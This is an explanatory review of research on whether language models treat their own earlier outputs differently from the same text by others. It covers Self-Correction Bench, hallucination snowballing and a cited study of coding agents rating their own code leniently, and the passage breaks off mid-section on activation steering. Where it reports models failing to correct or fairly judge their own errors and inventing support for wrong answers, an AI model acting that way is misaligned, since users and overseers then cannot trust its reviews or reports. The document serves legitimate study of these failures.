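# How language models treat their own earlier outputs compared with the same text from others

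## What counts as a model's own text, and three explanations to tell apart

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The words a model has already produced in a conversation become part of its input, along with the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the output of any tools.

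Researchers have studied whether models treat their own earlier words differently from the same words when they seem to come from someone else, for instance by correcting them less readily or rating them more favourably. The typical experiment keeps a passage the same and changes who appears to have written it. A difference between the two conditions is easy to misread, because speakers in written dialogue usually agree with what they just said, and a model that has learned to predict dialogue will reproduce this pattern for any speaker. A model's agreement with its own past words might be an example of that pattern, or it might depend on the model having written them.

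The distinction matters in practice because coding agents now review software changes they wrote themselves. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice. If a review is lenient because of where the code appears in the conversation, a developer can avoid this by pasting the code into a fresh conversation. If the model is responding to the code as its own writing, the review may be lenient there too. The distinction also matters for comparisons with people, who tend to judge a past choice more kindly because they made it.

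### How a conversation reaches the model

Before a model processes a conversation, software turns it into a single string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running language models, explains that a chat is still just a sequence of tokens, and that a chat model continues it like any other text. The string gets its structure from role labels, which are tags that mark a message as coming from the user, the assistant (the model), a tool or the system (the developer's instructions). Formats differ, even between two chat models built on the same underlying model, Mistral-7B. One marks the start and end of the user's messages and gives the replies no speaker tag, while the other puts the speaker's role at the start of every message. Many formats also end the string with a label that opens the assistant's reply, because without it the model may continue the user's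 message instead of replying.

Here is a four-line conversation in two versions. The wording stays the same throughout, and only the label on line 3 changes.

| Line | Text | Label in version A | Label in version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Answer briefly. | system | system |
| 2 | What is 17 times 6? | user | user |
| 3 | 17 times 6 is 112. | assistant | user |
| 4 | Is that right? | user | user |

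The product is 102. In version A the mistake looks like the model's own, and in version B it looks like the user's guess. The model then writes the next message. The versions differ in more than the label, because in version B the user has three lines in a row, which changes the rhythm of turns. Tsui (2025) moved errors between the two roles in a similar way in *Self-Correction Bench*, and notes that such a design cannot vary the role and the position in the turn separately. Tsui therefore limits the conclusions to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship.

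Nothing in version A shows whether the model produced line 3. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, Claude's API does not keep the conversation between requests by default. The developer's program sends the full history with every request, and the developer can write the earlier assistant messages by hand. A newer option stores the conversation on Anthropic's side for a few minutes between requests, so the program doesn't have to send it again.

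While a model runs, software usually also keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens already processed. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that this cache adds no information, because its contents follow from the model's other internal values by fixed arithmetic. When they removed the cache and recomputed everything from scratch, always taking the most probable token, all six of their models produced exactly the same output as before. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, but the argument depends on their architecture, not their size. The cache therefore holds no separate record of who wrote the text. If a person types the exact words the model would have written, under the same label and after the same messages, the model's computation is the same as if it had written them.

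A model still has clues about authorship. As it processes a message, it predicts the text at each position, and text from the same model will tend to fit those predictions. Experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that some models, particularly Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, use such earlier predictions to tell an intended output from an unintended one. Any evidence a model has about who wrote a passage must therefore come from the string itself or from how well it fits the model's own predictions.

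### Three things "own" can mean

A passage can be a model's own because it appears in the assistant's turn (role label), because the model generated it (true author), or because somebody states in the prompt that the model wrote it (stated author). Any one of these can be true without the others. If an experimenter types "17 times 6 is 112" under the assistant label, the sentence is the model's own by role label only. If the model did write the sentence and the experimenter copies it into a user's message, it is the model's own by true author only. If a user falsely says "you told me yesterday that 17 times 6 is 112", the sentence is the model's own by stated author only.

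Published work uses the word in all of these ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, define it by the role label because a deployed model has only the conversation as its record of what it wrote. They put the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and call the assistant version the model's own message, whoever wrote it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, write of self-generated errors, but they inserted the wrong claims into the model's reasoning themselves, so they too vary the label. Khullar and colleagues separate the meanings most carefully. They distinguish explicit attribution (a sentence in the prompt names the author) from implicit attribution (the passage appears where the model's own output would), and they separately vary whether the model actually generated the passage.

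### Terms used in the experiments

A prefill is text that an experimenter places in the assistant's turn to look as if the model wrote it. Anthropic uses the word only for an assistant message at the end of the conversation, which the model then continues. In Anthropic's example, the user asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", the prefill is "The answer is (" and the model adds the letter C. Claude models after the 4.5 generation don't support prefills in this narrow sense, but developers can still insert invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Most other closed models also don't give developers fine control over how a reply starts, so Tsui worked mainly with open models.

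On-policy text is text that the model itself generated in the same context in which it now reads it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions; a language model's policy is its set of next-token probabilities. Off-policy text can come from another model, a person or the experimenter, but it can also be the model's own words moved to a different context. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, for example, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked a model to describe haggis and saved its opening words, "Haggis is". They then placed those words at the start of its reply to a different request, to think of a food. They count the words as off-policy there because the model had not produced them in answer to that request. A borderline case arises with the many current models that write out some reasoning before they answer. If the software later removes that reasoning from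 the record, even a genuine reply appears in a slightly different context from the one in which the model produced it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers make an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. They then post-train it on dialogues to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want. Given only the line "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with more quiz questions, while a post-trained model answers "Paris". A base model will still write the assistant's replies if its input is laid out as a dialogue, so experimenters can run many of the same tests before and after post-training.

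Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gives one word a probability of 98% and another 2% has an entropy of about 0.10 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Perplexity measures how surprising a given text is to the model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to the text's tokens. A three-token text with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had given equal probability to four tokens at every step. In on-policy text, the expected negative log-probability of a token equals the entropy of the distribution that produced it.

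A judge model is a language model that scores or compares outputs. Tsui, for example, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check whether each reply reached the correct answer. This gets more complicated when the judge also wrote some of the outputs.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model doesn't correct "17 times 6 is 112" in version A of the conversation above. The simplest explanation is text-level coherence, the tendency to continue any text consistently with what came before, whoever wrote it. Documents usually don't contradict themselves from one line to the next, so a continuation that builds on 112 may be more probable than one that corrects it. If this explanation is right, the model should be just as unlikely to correct the sentence in version B.

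Speaker-level consistency is a model's tendency to make each speaker in a transcript agree with that speaker's earlier words, whether or not the speaker is the model. The underlying idea predates most of the experiments. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting text can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced it, such as beliefs and goals, and that these inferences affect the text it predicts next. Marks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to chat, treating the Assistant as one of many characters a model can simulate. A character who has just said 112 will probably stand by it. The user is also a character, so if an experimenter has the model write the user's next message in version B, the model should make the user stand by 112 too.

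Self-directed consistency is a model's agreement with earlier text that depends on the model having written it, beyond any agreement the role label produces. G. and Lindsey give a reason to think something like this could arise. Post-training usually trains only the assistant's outputs, often selecting them for performance or human approval instead of likelihood. A model trained this way might stop treating the Assistant as one character among others and start treating its outputs as actions that determine its own future input. They call this a shift from simulation to enaction.

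The table gives each explanation in its pure form, using invented numbers. Each number is the percentage of trials in which a model keeps a wrong statement that it could have corrected, assuming it finds every statement equally plausible. The last column also assumes that the model can recognise its own text in the assistant's turn and is not misled by false statements about authorship.

| Role label | True author | Stated author | Text-level coherence (invented) | Speaker-level consistency (invented) | Self-directed consistency (invented) |
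| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| assistant | this model | none | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| assistant | another model | none | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| user | this model | none | 60 | 40 | 40–80 |
| user | another model | none | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| user | another model | this model | 60 | 40–80 | 40 |
| assistant | this model | another model | 60 | 40–80 | 80 |

The ranges show where an explanation doesn't predict a single result. Under speaker-level consistency, a sentence about authorship is another cue to who is speaking, but it is unclear how much weight it has relative to the role label. Under self-directed consistency, the result when the text is in the user's turn depends on whether the model can still recognise the text as its own.

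An experimenter can distinguish text-level coherence from the other two explanations by moving a statement from the assistant's turn to the user's. Distinguishing those two from each other requires keeping the assistant label and changing the true author, as in the top two rows. A real model may also show more than one of these tendencies. Suppose it kept 80% of its own errors and 65% of another model's under the assistant label, but 40% of either under the user label (these figures are also invented). The label would then account for part of the effect and authorship for the rest.

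If the text and the model reading it are both fixed, it makes no difference who wrote the text, because the computation is identical. To test the effect of true authorship, experimenters therefore collect texts from several models and have each model read all of them, as G. and Lindsey do, and as Khullar and colleagues do. Self-directed consistency would then show up as each model treating its own texts differently from how the other models treat them. But a model's own texts are also usually less surprising to it, and they contain the mistakes it is prone to make. A model that repeats its own wrong answer may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Tsui gets around this by inserting ready-made errors and checking that the model can correct the same errors in a user's message, though this means the model did not write the errors being tested.

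Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models a lot of practice in responding to users, tools and system messages, but very little in finding and rejecting false claims in their own reasoning. Models would then tend to leave errors under the assistant label uncorrected, whoever wrote them. This would match the speaker-level column of the table even if the models had no wish to be consistent. Having the model write the user's next message helps test this explanation, because a lack of practice at correcting the assistant would not lead the model to write a user who stands by 112.

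## What a pure text predictor would do with its earlier words

A simple formula captures Andreas's idea that a model trained only to predict text can infer a writer's beliefs and goals. If z stands for these and other hidden traits, such as how careful the writer is, the best possible prediction is a weighted average:

p(next | history) = Σ_z p(z | history) p(next | z, history)

The first factor is the probability of each kind of speaker given the text so far. The second is the probability that this kind of speaker would write the next word. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues write a language model's predictions in this form, though they note that training fits the left side directly and never computes the right side. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) gives a reason to think models approximate the right side anyway.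 It shows that a model can learn to infer a hidden variable from its prompt when its training text is a mixture of simple random processes.

### Consistency without a self

Take two types of speaker who are equally common. Asked a certain question, the first type answers "A" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and otherwise they answer "B". Before anyone speaks, the chance of "A" is 0.5. Once a speaker has said "A", the probability that this speaker is of the first type is

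(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the probability that the same speaker says "A" again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second "A" it rises to 0.89. For another speaker whose type has nothing to do with the first speaker's, the chance of "A" stays at 0.5. A good predictor will therefore make each speaker agree with their own earlier words, and it will do this for the assistant, the user or a character in a play.

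The result changes if both speakers are reporting the same fact. Suppose z is whether a shop is open, and each speaker independently gets this right 90% of the time. After one speaker says "open", the chance that the next report is also "open" is 0.82, whichever speaker makes it. Many conversations fall between these two cases, because people form separate beliefs about the same facts. In the middle row of this table, each speaker has a fixed belief that matches the fact with probability 0.9, and states that belief with probability 0.9.

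| What the speakers have in common | Same speaker repeats "A" | Other speaker says "A" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| One fact, but separate beliefs about it | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| One fact that both report directly | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The same formula produces both the top row, which looks like speaker-level consistency, and the bottom row, which looks like text-level coherence. Moving a statement from the assistant's turn to the user's might therefore produce a large change for opinions and a small one for arithmetic, even if the model has no special way of treating its own words.

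*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly describes chat models as simulators that keep a set of possible characters open and never settle on one. It compares this to a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. The model hasn't chosen one, and makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones. The object it finally names fits them too, but if the user asks for the final answer again, the model may name a different object. The paper doesn't assume that the model stores a list of characters anywhere.

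Reliability can also be one of the hidden traits. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers with shared features into personas, and use these to tell true statements from false ones. A mistake would then be evidence about the persona. Suppose 10% of speakers are careless and get 40% of their statements wrong, while the rest get 2% wrong. A speaker's first statement has a 5.8% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the chance that the speaker is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance that the next statement is wrong rises to 28%. A model that reads a mistake in its own turn and continues as a pure predictor should therefore be more likely to make further mistakes, including ones it could have avoided.

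### Why an agent should not learn from its own guesses

It makes sense to infer things about other people from what they write, but Ortega and colleagues argue that the same inference goes wrong when the model wrote the words itself. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of the expert learns that an opened box contains a prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

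The proposed solution is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(a) in causal notation. An intervention sets a value regardless of the causes that would normally determine it. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice didn't depend on where the prize was, so it carries no information about the prize's location.

The same applies to the example with two types of speaker. Suppose the model answers on behalf of a speaker whose type it doesn't know, and samples "A" with probability 0.5. If it treats this "A" as evidence of the speaker's type, its next answer is "A" with probability 0.82. If it treats the "A" as an intervention, the probability of each type stays at 0.5, and so does the probability of another "A".

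In a conversation, let x₁ be the user's first word, x₂ the model's reply and x₃ the user's response. Ortega and colleagues give the corrected inference as

p(z | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ p(x₃ | z, x₁, x₂) p(x₁ | z) p(z)

Ordinary inference would also include p(x₂ | z, x₁), the probability that such a speaker would write the model's reply. The corrected version drops this factor but keeps the user's response, so the model can still learn from how people react to what it wrote. The reply still affects the next-word prediction for each z. A model that follows this rule can therefore finish a sentence it has started or stick to a format, but it doesn't count its own claim as support for that claim.

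A simulated gambling problem shows the effect of this. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert being imitated picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which machine is best and plays 20 rounds. When it treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in only one of three sample runs. In another, it chose the same bad machine 19 times out of 20, with only five payouts in the whole run. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and moved towards the best one in all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but they show how a model can keep repeating itself without any preference for its own words.

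A model that recognised its own guesses and handled them correctly would agree with them less than with the same statements from a well-informed author. If a model instead agrees more with its own text than with equally plausible text by others, neither pure prediction nor correct handling of its own guesses explains the extra agreement, unless the model has a good reason to trust what it wrote.

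A model sometimes has good reason to treat its earlier answer as evidence, for example when the software has removed the reasoning behind it. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be true, and the model answered "A" after checking a document that gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the document and the reasoning are now gone, the answer is the only trace of them, and the model should give A a probability of 0.9. This doesn't conflict with the argument about interventions, because the answer really did depend on the fact in question. If the model had only guessed from text that is still visible, the guess would add no evidence.

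A second exception concerns statements that make themselves true. Ortega and colleagues note that a choice does settle the situation if it comes first and the situation depends on it. If a model playing a character writes that the character grew up in Lyon, that becomes true of the character. The same goes for a name the model has given to a variable in a program. The model should stick to these choices, but it should be willing to drop a wrong product of 17 and 6.

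Whether a model treats a choice as evidence or as an intervention also matters less when other evidence is plentiful. If the context reveals the hidden variable, both approaches lead to the same prediction. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) gives a more general condition for agents that imitate an expert. The two approaches give similar results when most of the information about the hidden variable comes from how the environment responds, and diverge when most of it comes from the expert's choices. By this reasoning, a coding agent that runs tests after every change should be less likely to be misled by its own earlier outputs than a chatbot that gets no feedback.

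Training can in principle teach a model to treat its own earlier words correctly. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act, asking an expert what they would have done at that point, and training the model on the expert's answer. The expert must be available during training, and they leave open how to do this from recorded demonstrations alone. *Shaking the foundations* also warns that training a model on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions.

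A later experiment suggests the opposite. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) used a game in which experts set levers according to a code. The model could learn to infer the first ten settings, but the last five depended on information that only the experts had. It learned that whenever an expert used one of these five levers, the lever ended up in the right position, and it then assumed the same about levers it had used itself. Fine-tuning the model on its own play reduced this error, probably because the records showed moves by a player who didn't know the code. Post-training on a chat model's own replies might have a similar effect. G. and Lindsey found that a post-trained model was less uncertain when reading its own text than other models' text, while the base model showed almost no difference.

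### Errors that lead to more errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that models build on their own mistakes. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any working. They were often wrong, and then made up support for the answer. GPT-4, for example, claimed that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked about such claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%.

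Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards continuations consistent with the context. The models knew enough to reject many of the claims, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain them. But the new session both removed the earlier answer and asked a narrower question, and either change could have helped. The researchers also didn't try placing the wrong "No" in a user's message, so the result fits a general tendency to keep text coherent as well as it fits explanations that depend on who gave the answer. Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced wrong answers, but when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, it had usually built on an earlier mistake in its working.

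In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) edited models' histories directly. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word and the model had to add the word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote false totals into the model's earlier turns at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the word's number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

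Accuracy fell as the share of false totals rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models more toward success than toward a likely continuation, or that removing old reasoning let them start each turn fresh. Reasoning before answering is now common, so the effect may be weaker in current models.

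Sinha and colleagues describe the change as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors", which is close to the careless speaker in the calculation above. They wrote the false totals themselves, so the effect can't depend on the model having produced them. They didn't test false totals in the user's turn, a comparison that experiments on the self-correction blind spot add. Task difficulty also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a counter that only goes up by one stayed accurate where the running sum failed.

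Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied errors that models made on their own in long factual answers. In Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio between the two probabilities rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 as the models got larger, partly because larger models made fewer unsupported claims after supported ones. Chakrabarti reduced the influence of hard topics by looking only at answers that contained both kinds of claim. Even so, two neighbouring claims may both be wrong because the model knows little about that part of the topic, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the first error caused the second.

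Removing a model's replies from the conversation is a more direct way to measure their influence. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, did this with real conversations and four models, including GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5 judge the new replies. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full history, or better. In one conversation, the user asked for code using one method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from its earlier reply, which caused a bug. When that reply was removed, the new code was correct. The study also found that 36.4% of the users' messages were self-contained, so answering them didn't require the history.

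Huang and colleagues ran their main experiment on logged assistant replies that the tested models hadn't written. Replacing these replies with a placeholder lowered quality slightly. When the history contained the tested model's own replies, removing them often made little difference. This would make sense if a model's own replies mostly contain things it could work out again, but the researchers didn't design the comparison to test authorship.

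In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations where the user reveals a task's requirements bit by bit. They replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, scores rose slightly, by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies gave almost the same gain as using it once (0.068 and 0.069), so shorter context wasn't the reason for the improvement.

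They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. A failed attempt at a pass/fail task can only stay the same or improve, and each conversation offered several chances, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. These experiments show that earlier replies can do harm, but not that the same text would do less harm if it came from another speaker.

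### Dialogues between other people

Having a model continue a conversation between two other people can separate speaker-level from self-directed consistency. If the model keeps each person consistent with their own earlier words, its own past behaviour can't be the reason. A few studies have done something similar, mostly testing consistency of style.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen Gemma and Llama models take over one side of everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They compared the first line each model wrote with the five human lines before it. On most measures, such as length and function-word use, the model's line was more like the earlier lines of the person it had replaced than the other person's. The original human lines showed the same pattern. Names were an exception, as models tended to repeat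 them from the most recent line, which always came from the other person. Half the models were base models, so the pattern doesn't seem to require post-training. But the prompts labelled the two people as user and assistant, which makes this a weaker test of third-party dialogue.

Results from older models are less consistent. In *Attribution and Alignment*, Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2, DialoGPT and OPT continue transcripts of phone calls and of pairs working with maps. The human speakers reused more of their own individual words than their partner's, but they reused more of their partner's multi-word phrases than their own, among the phrases the researchers tracked. The models reproduced these differences only partly, and inconsistently across models and transcripts.

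Only *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) tested what speakers claim. It gave DialoGPT pairs of contradictory statements, such as "i am a nurse" and "i am a kindergarten teacher", with or without a marker for a change of speaker. In 59% of 4,041 pairs, the model assigned the second statement a lower probability when the speaker stayed the same, where chance would be 50%. Some pairs weren't real contradictions, which would weaken the effect. But the marker itself may change the probability of any sentence that follows it, and the test included no compatible pairs to check this. DialoGPT is also very small by current standards, at 345 million parameters.

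No published experiment appears to compare how often a current model makes a third person stand by an error with how often it stands by the same error in the assistant's turn. A test could use a script where Ana wrongly tells Ben that 17 times 6 is 112, Ben asks whether that is right, and the model writes Ana's answer. Another version would give Ana's lines to the assistant. If Ana and the assistant kept the wrong answer equally often, speaker-level consistency would be enough to explain the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant kept it more often, the cause could be self-directed consistency, post-training that affects everything under the assistant label, or a difference in how reliable the model predicts Ana and an assistant to be. Experimenters could test the effect of predicted reliability by describing Ana as careful in some scripts and careless in others. The script would also need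 to be plain text, because in a chat format the model would write Ana's answer inside its own turn.

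## Correcting the same error in the model's turn and in the user's turn

A model makes more mistakes when its own earlier turns contain false statements, but the same statements might do as much harm in a user's message. To test whether it matters whose turn contains the error, Tsui's Self-Correction Bench puts the same wrong statement in either the assistant's turn or the user's message and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer.

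### How the benchmark works

In the simplest task, the user asks for 1 + 1. In one condition, the assistant's turn already contains "The answer is 3." Tsui omits the end-of-turn marker so the model can continue and correct itself. In the other condition, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. Neither prompt asks the model to check anything, because that would have made the two conditions less alike.

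The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5, short for "Self-correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial tasks, such as naming the letter after A, with wrong answers generated by a program. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems, each with a solution in which GPT-4.1 planted one mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder competition problems with wrong solutions that a fine-tuned GPT-4 produced. For the last two, the main results cover cases where the solution contains a mistake but doesn't yet give a final answer.

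The blind spot compares the two success rates:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is one minus the ratio of its accuracy with the error in its own turn to its accuracy with the same error in the user's message. It is 0 if the error's position makes no difference, 1 if the model only ever corrects the user's version, and negative if the model does better in its own turn. On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 1.9% of trials with the error in its own turn and 65.2% with the error in the user's message, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971.

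A ratio like this can make a small difference look large. On PRM800K-SC, the same model scored 2.0% and 18.1%, which gives a blind spot of 0.89, although the gap is only 16 percentage points and the model usually failed in both positions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger gap on that dataset, 30 points, but a blind spot of only 0.34.

### Results with and without reasoning

Tsui tested 14 open models that answered without a separate reasoning phase. The table gives their average accuracy. In the last column, the error is in the assistant's turn, with the word "Wait" added after it.

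| Dataset | Error in the assistant's turn | Error in the user's message | Assistant's turn plus "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-235B corrected 7.3% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn, while the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B corrected 19.0%. Lack of space to write didn't explain the blind spot. With four times the token limit on PRM800K-SC, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 77.5% to 93.8% when the error was in the user's message, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% when it was in its own turn. The gap also appeared in a non-mathematical task, tracking objects as people swap them, where Qwen3-14B succeeded 99.6% of the time with the error in the user's message and 9.6% with it in its own turn.

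The two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots between 0.16 and 0.79. Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest dataset, where it corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn. This may be because an error like "The answer is 3." is already a complete reply, so the model can stop there. Tsui found that several open models, including Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, often wrote nothing after the error. A model has to write something when the error comes from a user. But stopping early can't explain the whole gap, because the average gap was larger on GSM8K-SC, where the model still had a solution to finish.

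Models that reason before answering had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning using the same weights. It averaged 4.6% across the three datasets without reasoning and 89.4% with it, so it clearly had the knowledge to fix most of these errors. The 64.5% average blind spot applies only to use without reasoning, which is less common now than it was in 2025.

### Errors the models made themselves

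Planted errors may be easier to spot than the errors a model makes on its own, so Tsui took wrong answers by three small models (Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) from two existing collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2. The models had left these errors uncorrected in their finished answers. When Tsui showed each model its own wrong answers in a user's message, it corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the collection.

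This is a lower bound on what the models could have caught. Each model had one attempt and no instruction to look for mistakes, so a failure doesn't prove that it couldn't find the error. Some of the problems were also too hard. Without ProcessBench's two hardest problem sets, the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of the errors.

The samples are small, and the lowest figure, 4.3%, has a margin of error of 3.4 points. A second attempt will also sometimes succeed by luck, whether the first appears in the model's turn or the user's. To show that putting the error in the user's message made the difference, an experiment would have to give the models a comparable second attempt with the error in their own turn.

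Even so, models corrected 88.1% of the planted GSM8K-SC errors in a user's message but only around a tenth of their own mistakes at best. The problems differ, but a model is also likely to find its own mistakes convincing. Moving an answer into a user's message may therefore help much less in everyday use than the 64.5% average suggests.

### The training-data explanation

Tsui attributes this to models having seen few examples of an assistant correcting itself. People who write model answers for fine-tuning usually write them without errors, and people who rate answers tend to prefer error-free ones. To check this, Tsui counted sentences that start with a correction word, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", in eight public training datasets. In five ordinary datasets, only 5–10% of responses contained such a sentence. In two large datasets of reasoning traces, the median response contained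 30 such sentences in one dataset and 170 in the other. Those traces are much longer than ordinary responses, which accounts for part of the difference.

The models' outputs fit this explanation. On GSM8K-SC, the models wrote 179.5% more correction words when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own turn. This is only a correlation, since a model that is correcting an error will use such words anyway.

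In a more direct test, fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. A comparison of two Llama 70B models gives weaker evidence for the same effect, because the models differ in more than their exposure to corrections. On the object-tracking task, DeepSeek's version, which was fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, had a blind spot of 0.02, compared with 0.86 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

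Tsui also suggested that reinforcement learning teaches models to pause and correct themselves, because it rewards them for reaching the right answer. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word "Wait". In 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly used the word, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 started using it.

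These findings support Tsui's emphasis on training data, at least for the word "Wait". They also show that a model can get much better at maths without ever writing it, so the number of correction words is a poor measure of how well a model corrects itself.

If the training-data explanation is right, the blind spot is a learned tendency to leave errors in the assistant's turn uncorrected, regardless of who wrote them, much as Chen and colleagues suspect.

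### What adding "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%, without any training. For several models, the result was close to that of a reasoning model built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3's average rose from 57.8% to 91.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's 90.8%.

The added word both suggests that something is wrong and stops the model from ending its turn. Tsui also tried "But" and "However", which helped less than "Wait" on all three datasets (61.1% and 60.2% on GSM8K-SC, against 79.6%). The choice of word therefore matters, but all three words hint at an objection. A neutral word would show how much of the gain comes simply from making the model continue. Kou and colleagues tried one in their own tests and found that inserting "Wait," led to no more changed values than inserting "Next,". Their test differs from Tsui's, so it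 doesn't overturn the result, but it makes a neutral comparison on Self-Correction Bench more important.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) disturbed the reasoning of reasoning models in various ways and added "Wait" immediately afterwards. This helped the models recover from some kinds of disturbance but not all.

Self-Correction Bench has another limitation here. Every trial contains an error, so anything that makes a model more willing to change its mind can raise the score, even if it would also make the model abandon correct statements. Kou and colleagues included correct statements in a separate test of the words models write on their own. They gave OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, the start of a solution either with or without an arithmetic error, and checked whether "Wait" appeared within the next two sentences. They measured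 how well the word separated the two cases with a standard formula from signal detection:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means the word appears equally often with and without an error. Before reinforcement learning, "Wait" followed 47.1% of the starts with an error and 19.9% of those without, for a d′ of 0.77. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4% respectively, for a d′ of 1.29. The word became a better sign of an error, but it also appeared more often after starts without one.

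### Steering along the conversational-role direction

Tsui also looked for the effect inside the models. While a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. To find what changes with the speaker, Tsui compared the model's activations when the same error was in the two positions:

d = (average activations, error in the assistant's turn) − (average activations, error in the user's message)

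This difference, d, is the conversational-role direction. The experimenter then adds a multiple of it, αd, to the activations while the model writes. A negative α moves the activations towards their state when the error comes from the user. The text and its role labels don't change.

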